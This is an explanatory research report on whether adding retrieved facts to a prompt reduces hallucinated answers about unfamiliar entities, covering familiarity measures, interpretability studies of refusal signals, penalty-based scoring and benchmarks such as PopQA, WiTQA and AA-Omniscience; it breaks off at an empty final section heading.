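# Giving a language model facts about entities it does not know: does it reduce hallucinated reasoning?

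## Unfamiliar names, added context and how the effect is measured

A language model can write fluently about a person or company even if it learned no facts about them in training. Context injection means putting such facts in the prompt, beside the name. People mostly do it to stop the model from making things up. To judge whether it works, we need to measure both whether the model is right more often and whether it is confidently wrong less often, because a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

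Suppose someone asks a language model whether a new tariff on imported steel would hurt Marrowby Instruments, a fictional company, and why. In the name-only version of the prompt, the model may reply that Marrowby, a Sheffield maker of surgical tools, buys most of its steel abroad and faces a sharp rise in costs. This sounds plausible, but the model guessed every fact about the company from its name. The other version adds a short database record, which lists Marrowby as a violin and cello maker founded in 1987, based in Leeds, with 40 employees. The model then stops describing a maker of surgical tools, but it may still write that Marrowby imports its steel strings from Germany and will have to raise prices, although the record doesn't mention strings or suppliers. The record may also belong to a different company called Marrowby Instruments, in which case the model's reasoning may be coherent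 but apply to the wrong company.

An entity is a particular thing with a name or identifier, such as Marrowby, a gene or a court case. An entity is unfamiliar to a model if the model stored few or no facts about it in training, even if its name appeared in the training data. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its trained weights, without help from the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step automatically picks the text to add for each question. The added facts often come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as "Marrowby Instruments, headquartered in, Leeds".

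A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the supplied context does not support. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts a similar distinction from earlier work between factuality errors, which conflict with the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions. Even if the German strings turned out to exist, the record would not support the sentence about them. Hallucinated reasoning is a rationale whose steps rest on invented facts or unsupported links, whether or not the final answer is right. A confident error is a wrong answer given without warning when the model could have declined. Abstention is declining to answer or pointing out that information is missing. Marrowby's record is not sufficient context, meaning that it lacks the information needed for a definite answer, so the model has good grounds to abstain.

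### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a particular birthday has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by way of a yes/no task: given a candidate statement, is it valid? They prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, gets that yes/no task wrong. For patternless facts the bound takes this form, with probability of at least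 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a failure of calibration, which is broadly the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Einstein's birthday appears all over the web, but a less famous person's may appear in only one obituary. If 20% of birthday facts appear once among a billion examples, the bound is about 19%. The link between facts seen once and errors goes back to Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next item will be new.

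Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Training after the pretraining stage could in principle teach a model to decline. They argue that it fails to do so because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which is higher than the score for declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this scoring.

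The same argument applies to models that can search, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing decisive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the work, adds that some questions cannot be answered however well a model searches. This argument about incentives does not measure how much of any given model's guessing comes from the way people test it, but it gives a reason to expect that extra text alone will not stop models from guessing.

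### Measuring familiarity

Fame is a weak predictor of whether a model will recognise a name. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that citation counts explained only about a fifth of the variation in how widely models recognised 603 researchers.

For their alternative, NameRank, they asked 36 models the same question about each of 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other entities. The question begins "Tell me what you know about [name], who [context]", where the context gives a role, an affiliation and a field but no achievements. They also invited the models to reply "unknown". Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then checked each reply against a reference answer. A reply earned credit only if it contained a specific fact that was true of that exact entity, that nobody could have guessed, and that the question did not give away. An entity's NameRank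 is the share of the 36 models that earned credit, so a score of 0.12 means that about four of them gave such a fact.

Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, computer science faculty 0.55, and gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Li and Shi also ran fictional people and tools through the whole procedure, and these scored about 0.01, so guesswork earns almost nothing. (Fictional papers did a little better, at 0.06, because a descriptive title gives away the topic.)

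A model can see a name in training without learning who the person is. The engineers listed in the DeepSeek-V3 technical report became findable as a group when it appeared in December 2024. Models with training data from before that date recognised 1% of them on average, and later models recognised 12%. But recognition of long-established names rose by 35 percentage points between the same two groups of models, because the later models were better, so the engineers' 11-point gain was smaller than the general improvement. An unfamiliar entity is therefore defined by the facts a model has stored about it rather than by the model's exposure to its name.

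Models could always answer "unknown". Of the 128,349 replies that gave some other answer, 43,831 (34%) contained no creditable fact. Some of these only restated the question or kept to generalities, so the 34% is not a hallucination rate. Others were complete biographies of the wrong person, which are hard to spot by appearance. On a standard measure of textual similarity to the reference answer, uncredited replies averaged 0.80 and credited ones 0.88, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

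Asking the models did not solve the problem either. Li and Shi had three models pick which of two names they knew more about. Among entities the models knew, the choices followed general fame and bore almost no relation to the depth of each model's own answers. The models did much better with fictional names, preferring one to a known name only once in 684 pairings. NameRank has a weakness too, because its scores depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-5.1 credited 42% of a sample of replies and Gemini credited 57% of the same sample, though both put the groups in the same order. The score is therefore good for ranking names by familiarity, but less good for setting a threshold for familiarity.

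### From a name to a prompt

Once a name looks unfamiliar, someone has to find the facts and add them to the prompt. This takes five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

The software first works out which entity the name refers to. Pons, Bilalli and Queralt (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation*, describe the usual routine of spotting the name in the text, listing the entities it could mean and choosing one. For "Justin" in a passage that mentions the MTV awards, they have a language model choose between classes such as musician and politician, which rules out Justin Trudeau. When only candidates of the same class remain, they add a short Wikipedia description of each and ask the model to pick. Their candidate lists hold ten entities, and the right one is not always among them. This is a serious problem for obscure entities, because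 Marrowby the violin maker may have no entry while a better-known namesake has a long one.

Models also tend to choose the more famous meaning of a name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that a company shares with something else, such as Apple and Boeing. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time overall. Without a hint about the type of entity, they were right 85% of the time when the question called for the meaning they favoured and 75% when it called for the other. None of them ever chose the founder when asked for Boeing's date of birth.

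Those models are now old, but newer ones still guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the part of each question that made clear who or what it was about. Each of five models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The models hedged their wrong guesses no more often than their other wrong answers, and only a handful of answers said who or what the model had assumed the question was about.

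A database can cause the same confusion by itself. *DeepRefine* (2026) describes a knowledge base that lists a man only as "Ray Taylor", so it cannot distinguish him from anyone else with that name. Companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported the same difficulty in telling whether two entries describe one entity or two entities with similar names.

This is probably the worst of these failures. The fetched record is accurate but describes a different entity, and the model follows it faithfully, so a reviewer who compares the answer with the supplied text finds nothing wrong. An identifier such as a company registration number or a gene ID removes most of the risk, if one exists and the user has it.

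Once the entity is identified, the software fetches its record, which may be missing, out of date, or without the fact needed to answer the question. Even carefully collected documents can have such gaps. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested commercial retrieval products using one web document gathered for each of 1,000 factual questions, and 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer.

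The record then has to be turned into text. A program may write each database field as a short sentence, or just print the field names and values. Details get lost in this step, such as the year of a figure, its unit, or what a pronoun referred to. In another case from *DeepRefine*, the knowledge base had stored "the girl's phone number" without recording who the girl was. The retrieved facts therefore didn't answer a question about whose number it was, although the original conversation was about exactly that.

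Inserting the text is mostly trivial for one entity with a short record. It is harder in a prompt that compares twelve companies, because a fact can end up beside the wrong name, or a length limit can cut off a relevant line.

Finally, the prompt should tell the model whether the record is its only permitted source or an addition to what it can recall, and what to do if the record doesn't contain the answer. Models vary widely in how well they follow such instructions. Do Rosario and colleagues gave OpenAI's and Google's retrieval products the same instruction, including the wording to use when declining to answer. On the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, OpenAI's product answered anyway in 22% of trials and Google's in 98%.

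### Counting the errors

In an early test, now of historical interest, the size of the effect depended heavily on what was counted. Martino, Iannelli and Truong (2023), in *Knowledge Injection to Counter Large Language Model (LLM) Hallucination*, fine-tuned a very small model, bloom-560m, to write replies to online customer reviews. One version was given only the review, while the other was also given facts about the shop and the brand, which a template copied from a knowledge graph into the prompt. Experts counted claims such as phone numbers and addresses in the replies. With the added facts, correct claims per reply rose from 0.61 to 1.86, and incorrect ones fell from 0.23 to 0.19.

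Errors fell from 27% to 9% of all claims, nearly all because the replies contained more true claims. The number of false claims per reply fell only slightly, and with 64 replies in one group and 78 in the other, that difference could be noise. The knowledge graph was also used to grade the claims, so a model could score well by copying from it.

Suppose we ask a model one question about each of 100 unfamiliar entities, once with only the name and once with added context, and allow it to abstain.

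| | Name only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Declined | 60 | 10 |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 75% | 44% |

Accuracy rises fivefold, and the error rate among answers given falls from 75% to 44%. A paper could correctly report either figure as a success. But the user now receives 40 confident errors instead of 30, because the model has mostly stopped declining to answer.

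Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each right answer earns one point, each refusal earns zero and each wrong answer loses L points, the name-only run scores 10 − 30L and the run with context scores 50 − 40L. Context adds 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the scores are equal at L = 4 and context helps only if L is below 4.

Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty by stating a required confidence t in the test and deducting t/(1 − t) points per wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when p exceeds t. (For t = 0.75 their paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A penalty of 4 corresponds to t = 0.8, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 80% sure.

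At that penalty both runs in the example score −110, while a model that declined all 100 questions would score zero. The run with context scores above zero only if L is below 1.25. A system can therefore do better than the name-only run and still not be worth using where mistakes have serious consequences.

Do Rosario and colleagues applied the same penalty, four points per error, to real products, and their results were very different from the invented results. OpenAI's retrieval product used the same underlying model, gpt-5.4, as their comparison run without retrieval. With retrieval, right answers rose from 29% to 95%. The model declined to answer less often, 3% of the time instead of 16%, yet wrong answers still fell, from about 56% to between 2% and 3% across the three products.

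The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products, though its product came last on the penalty score. It matters more for interpreting the result that the documents contained the answer to 982 of the 1,000 questions, and that each answer was a short fact to look up. No record states the answer to Marrowby's tariff question, so there is little reason to expect the same steep drop there.

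### The comparisons a good experiment needs

Measuring the effect requires at least two runs, one with only the entities' names and one that adds true context, with the same entities, model and wording. Pairing the runs lets the experimenter compare the two answers about each entity. The totals alone cannot explain why the answers changed. In the invented example, they don't show how many of the 60 refusals became right answers and how many became confident errors.

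In the next run, the model gets the question about Marrowby with the record of an unrelated firm, clearly labelled as such and about as long as Marrowby's own. This record doesn't help with the question, so the model should answer and decline as it did with the name alone. If it answers far more often, the mere presence of official-looking text has made it more likely to answer, and part of the apparent gain from true context may have the same cause.

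Then the experimenter replaces the name with "Company A" and keeps the 1987 founding date, the 40 employees and the violins. If the entity is unfamiliar to the model, the results should match those with the name showing. If they get worse, the model was drawing on parametric knowledge, and the entity was less obscure than it seemed. If they get better, the name was misleading the model, as the word "Instruments" might. This method is less reliable for distinctive records, which can reveal the entity even without its name.

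Scoring needs as much care as the experimental conditions. For 11 people, Li and Shi added a clause to their question that named a tool or company the person had created. Recognition seemed to rise under an earlier scoring rule that gave credit for overlap with the reference answer, because the models were repeating the clause. Once the judge stopped crediting repetition, the average change was −0.01. Any grader of context injection risks the same error, because a reply that repeats the added context looks well informed.

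The most commonly omitted comparison is with a simple baseline that uses the same facts without a language model. For the tariff question, it could be a one-line rule that counts a company as exposed if its product category is metal goods, or a small regression on the fields of the record. If the baseline gets as many companies right as the model does, the facts are enough to explain the model's accuracy, and the model has added only a rationale that somebody has to check.

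## How a model registers that it does not know a name

How often a language model declines to answer depends partly on the name in the question. In the NameRank tests, Li and Shi found that models often replied "unknown" for little-known groups of people and almost never for the most famous ones, although some models never gave that reply and wrote a confident biography every time. A model that declines to answer about Marrowby Instruments but not about Boeing must process the two names differently. Researchers have found signals inside models that track this difference, and have altered them to see whether the answers change. Adding a record to the prompt might alter the same signals.

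### Separating known from unknown names

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, its internal state, which every layer updates. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because each helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the original list from the few entries that are not zero. Many of these entries, known as latents, turn out to respond to something a person can name, such as text about undisclosed information. In symbols:

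x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the token's internal state, a₁ is how active the first latent is, d₁ is that latent's direction (the fixed list of numbers it contributes), and b is a constant.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied existing autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and had the models complete sentences about them, such as one naming a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. This sorting is rough because a lucky guess can make an unfamiliar entity look known.

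They then looked at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For latents that mark unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. A latent might work for films but not for cities, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types and picked the top latent of each kind. Both the "known" latent and the "unknown" latent were in the middle layers. The unknown latent was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

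The two latents are useful but imperfect detectors. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested them on 800 entities that were not used to select the latents. When one known and one unknown entity were drawn at random, the known latent ranked the pair correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown latent about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Changing the signal to change the answer

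A latent can track familiarity without having any effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the internal state while the model is working:

new x = x + αd

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Adding the known direction lowered them only slightly, but editing the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown direction lowered them a lot. A larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before chat training had taught it to decline, so chat training seems to have used an existing signal.

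The paper is better known for two more striking effects. Steering makes the model refuse questions about entities it knows and invent attributes for entities it doesn't. The main text gives a single example of each. The model declines a question about a famous basketball player and makes up an answer about Wilson Brown.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, on questions about 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The steering direction was the model's average internal state for the well-known names minus its average for the rest. Subtracting this direction raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it cut refusals on the obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never caused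 a refusal and often made the output nonsensical. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same athletes used to test it, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new names.

These experiments show that strong enough steering changes refusals, but not that the model relies on the same signal without steering. When Che and Li repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, refusals rose from 33% to 79%, but the steering had driven the unknown latent far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. When they steered only at the name's last token and set the latent to a high but ordinary value, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be noise. An extreme value at the same token raised refusals by 12 points.

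The known latent did no better. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11 points higher when a question used an entity's common name (such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*) instead of a rare alias (BFP4F). Copying the whole internal state from the common name into the alias question recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known latent's value recovered none. The internal state at that token therefore contains whatever the model uses to recognise a name, but most of it lies outside this latent.

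Che and Li got larger effects from a direction like Brzezinka's, which averages over the whole internal state. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied its value from an unfamiliar name into a question about a familiar one. This reproduced 89% of the normal difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of name. The reverse swap, which made unfamiliar names look familiar, removed only 7% of the difference. In Gemma 2, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse swap removed 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to influence refusal at ordinary strengths too, but through mechanisms that differ between models, and other parts of the network may compensate when one mechanism changes.

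Some signals identify unfamiliar names perfectly but have almost no influence on refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a 2026 paper on four models, describes a direction in the models' activations that separated real from fake entities without error from the fifth layer onwards but barely changed the models' behaviour. Pushing the activations along this direction made fabrication worse, because a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer outweighed the effect.

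Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to the name. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differed only in the entity, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. From 64 such pairs, they computed a direction that raised and lowered abstention in Qwen3-4B, a small model. The same direction also changed how often the model declined ambiguous questions and harmful requests, so these kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism.

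### From the name to the answer

To name a film's director, a model has to move information from the film's title to the point where it writes the answer. It does this through attention heads, units that let one token draw on the internal states of earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues traced this path in Gemma 2 and found that early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes, such as the director, and carry them to the final token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word.

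These later attention heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown direction reduced their attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and steering with the known direction increased it. This suggests that the signal partly controls whether stored facts reach the answer. This doesn't fully explain refusal, because a model that retrieves no facts can still guess.

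Anthropic's researchers found a possible explanation for that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work for general readers, and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the details. The researchers split the model's internal state into features, which are much like latents. One group, which they label "can't answer", seems to be active by default whenever a user asks Claude something. Unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while familiar names activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress it and let the model answer.

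The main comparison used two questions about which sport a person plays. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and Claude answered basketball. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, those features stayed active and Claude declined to answer. Artificially activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

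Some interventions did not fit this account. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar names with missing facts

If recognising a name suppresses the default refusal, a model should mistakenly answer with confidence when it recognises the name but does not know the fact in question.

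When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Anthropic describes the general error as recognising a name while knowing nothing else about the person. The model also knew Karpathy's field, which is probably why its wrong answer was plausible.

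Brzezinka's results support this on a larger scale. A simple classifier using the internal state of Qwen3-14B ranked real Polish names above invented ones in 86% of pairs. Yet the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real entities, and it never declined to answer. Part of that 86% may reflect spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 79%. An earlier paper by Brzezinka, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), found the same gap in a family of Polish models, whose internal states separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but predicted much less reliably whether an answer would be right.

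Models carry some information about whether a particular fact is missing. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that an older Gemma model had answered rather than declined. They found that a latent that responds to text about undisclosed information also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its activity just before the answer ranked 73% of pairs correctly, although the model still gave the wrong answers.

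To decide which names need a record, Brzezinka proposes reading the familiarity signal before the model answers and sending only unfamiliar names to a retrieval system. Although that would reduce searches, it could skip cases like Karpathy's, where the name looks familiar but the model lacks the fact and most needs retrieval.

### What a record might do to the signal

Adding Marrowby's record to the prompt might make the model register the name as familiar. That could weaken its default refusal even when the record contains nothing about steel or tariffs. The model would then give a confident wrong answer to a question it would have declined if given only the name. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments on Claude and Gemma, but those experiments did not include facts about the names in the prompts.

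The closest evidence comes from questions about supplied passages. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on three sets of questions, two of which came with text. In the unanswerable cases from those two sets, either the passage lacked the answer or the researchers had removed a document needed to work it out. Just before each model began its reply, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention.

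The difference between the two distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and set, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the abstaining components cut wrongly attempted answers from 30% to 20%, but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the individual components did better, reducing needless refusals to 13% and making the decisions more accurate overall, so the models had information they were not using well.

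*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also looks for an internal signal that a passage lacks the answer, and reports that adding or removing the corresponding direction controls whether the model abstains. Together these results count against the simplest version of the inference, in which any text about an entity switches refusal off. A model can detect that a passage lacks the answer, but the passage may still push it towards answering if the signal comes too late or is too weak to prevent this.

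Neither paper compares the same question with and without its passage, so neither shows how the passage affected the signal. Searches found no 2025 or 2026 studies that measured familiarity signals both with and without the passage. Behavioural tests show that added text can make models abstain less, but this could happen without changing the familiarity signal. For example, a model may answer because a prompt containing a document resembles a reading exercise, where an answer is expected.

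An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a run to the usual comparison, with a passage that mentions Marrowby but gives no useful facts. If this passage raised the model's familiarity signal for the name and refusals fell, that would support the inference. The experimenter could then keep the passage but reset the signal to the value it has when the model sees only the name. If refusals returned, that would indicate that the passage had lowered them by raising the familiarity signal. If they didn't, the passage probably lowered refusals in some other way, or the reset missed a path by which the signal affected them.

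An easier check is to compare prompts that put the record before the question with prompts that put it after. These models process text from left to right, so the record can change the internal state at the question's first mention of the name only if it comes before the question. Models that never decline to answer, such as Qwen3-14B in Brzezinka's tests, have no refusal for the record to switch off, so its effect on their confident errors depends entirely on whether it replaces wrong answers with right ones.

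## Questions about obscure people and works, with and without retrieved text

How often retrieved text corrects a wrong answer depends largely on how well known the subject is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) showed this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that ten models answered with and without a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models are now outdated, but PopQA was designed to cover obscure subjects as well as the popular ones that dominated most earlier question sets.

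### PopQA

Mallen and colleagues sampled facts from Wikidata covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and turned each fact into a question with a fixed template, for example "In what city was [name] born?" They counted a reply as right if it contained any of the answers in Wikidata. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easy to collect but reflect readers' interest. NameRank is a more direct measure of what a model has stored.

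Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25%. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name can suggest their country, and "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about a colour.

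In the runs with retrieval, Mallen and colleagues put one retrieved paragraph before each question. They found it with either BM25, which matches words, or Contriever, a neural network trained to match questions with relevant passages. They also tried GenRead, which has the model write its own background paragraph. GenRead helped GPT-3 overall but did little for obscure subjects, presumably because a model can't write down a fact it lacks. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions.

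The most informative result compares GPT-3's two answers to each question, with and without Contriever's paragraph:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Adding a retrieved paragraph changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. GPT-3 had answered only 34% correctly without retrieval, so it lost nearly three in ten of its correct answers. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that changed to right but only 14% of those that changed to wrong, which suggests that bad search results were the main cause of the new errors. Most of these errors were on questions about popular subjects, where GPT-3 had more correct answers to lose.

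The PopQA results don't show whether retrieval made GPT-3 confidently wrong more or less often. The scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the 10% of answers that retrieval spoiled could include some where GPT-3 declined to answer.

### Retrieving only below a threshold

Since retrieval helped with obscure subjects and sometimes hurt with popular ones, Mallen and colleagues proposed using it only for the obscure ones. Their method, adaptive retrieval, works as follows. For each relation, take a set of practice questions with known answers and run the model on all of them, both with and without retrieval. Then try different popularity thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy, where

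accuracy at a threshold = (right answers with retrieval below it + right answers without retrieval at or above it) ÷ all questions

When a new question arrives, look up the subject's page views and retrieve only if they are below the threshold for that relation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 practice questions ask who directed a film, and 60 of the films have fewer than 5,000 page views a month. On those 60, the model gets 15 right without retrieval and 35 with it. On the other 40, it gets 30 right without retrieval and 24 with it. Never retrieving gives 45 right answers, always retrieving gives 59, and retrieving only for films with fewer than 5,000 views gives 65.

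The best version of adaptive retrieval on PopQA used GPT-3 with a combination of Contriever and GenRead. It reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Always picking the better of GPT-3's answers with and without Contriever's paragraph would have given 51%, so a threshold on popularity is a fairly good rule but misses some cases. Adaptive retrieval also halved the cost of running GPT-3. Smaller models gained little because they knew so few of the answers that retrieving almost every time was best.

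For someone who asks only about obscure entities, adaptive retrieval is the same as always retrieving. Marrowby would always fall below the threshold, so the software would always fetch its record. The measured gain comes from skipping retrieval for famous entities.

### Rare facts about famous names

Omitting retrieved text for famous names is risky when the question is about an obscure detail. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, built a question set called WiTQA to study this. For each of its 14,837 questions, they counted how often the entity appeared in facts extracted from Wikipedia, and how often it appeared there with the relation in question. George H. W. Bush, for example, appears very often, but his education comes up much less.

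GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale when asked where Bush studied. The BM25 retriever then fetched a passage about his presidential library, which is on a campus of Texas A&M University, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. When asked the same question about Ellen Litman, a much less famous novelist, GPT-3.5 at first incorrectly answered Stanford. Given a passage about her life, it correctly answered the University of Pittsburgh.

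Maekawa and colleagues split the questions into four groups at the median of each count, 12 for entities and 5 for entity-relation pairs. When both the entity and the fact were common, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right more than 80% of the time without retrieval, and only small models needed BM25. When both were rare, even GPT-4 did poorly, and retrieval generally helped every model.

Large models often answered correctly from memory when asked for a commonly stated fact about a rare entity. Rare facts about common entities were the hardest for BM25, whose top passage contained the answer less than 60% of the time. A search for a famous person finds hundreds of passages, but only a few mention the right detail. A rule that retrieves text only for obscure entities would leave these rare facts to the model's memory.

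Using both counts to decide when to retrieve raised accuracy by up to 10.1%. However, whether switching retrieval off ever helps depends on the search tool. In all four groups, two newer tools trained on questions about Wikipedia found a passage containing the answer more often than any of the models could recall the answer. When the researchers supplied the correct passage every time, every model improved, and the smallest, with 60 million parameters, reached 78%.

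In WiTQA, when a passage lacked the answer, the GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information. The scoring counted these replies as wrong, so some of the apparent harm from retrieval was models declining to answer. Maekawa and colleagues point out that pressing the models to answer anyway would probably raise accuracy but could also produce more wrong answers. They did not report refusals and wrong answers separately.

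### Recent models without search

Newer benchmarks count wrong answers and refusals separately. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from an older OpenAI test. The questions cover niche facts, such as how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's team in the 2017–18 season. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55% correctly and 44% wrongly, and declined 1%. Claude Opus 4 answered 19% correctly and 16% wrongly, and declined 65%.

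When the two models did answer, they were right about equally often, 56% and 54% of the time. If a right answer earns one point, Gemini scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.3 points, and Claude scores higher when the penalty is larger.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the penalty into the score. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and wrote software to generate 6,000 difficult questions in areas such as law, health and engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The two main measures are

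net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

At launch, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, or about half of all the questions. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question.

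The hallucination rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to get right, not of all the answers it gave. If a model learns more facts but makes the same number of mistakes, its rate rises even though users see no more errors. The share of all questions answered wrongly better reflects what users experience.

Scores have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is larger than a direct comparison with 2025 would suggest. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered roughly 59% correctly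 and 5% wrongly. Per 100 questions, Gemini gave about 9 fewer right answers than Claude and 17 fewer wrong ones, which is a better result for most of the uses that this report considers.

Newer models sometimes decline to answer less often than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, giving more right answers and more wrong ones, and that its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's published evaluations, reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview was right on 60% of a set of hard questions and unsure on 13%, which leaves 27% wrong. Strong models therefore still make many errors that retrieval could correct.

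### Recent models with search

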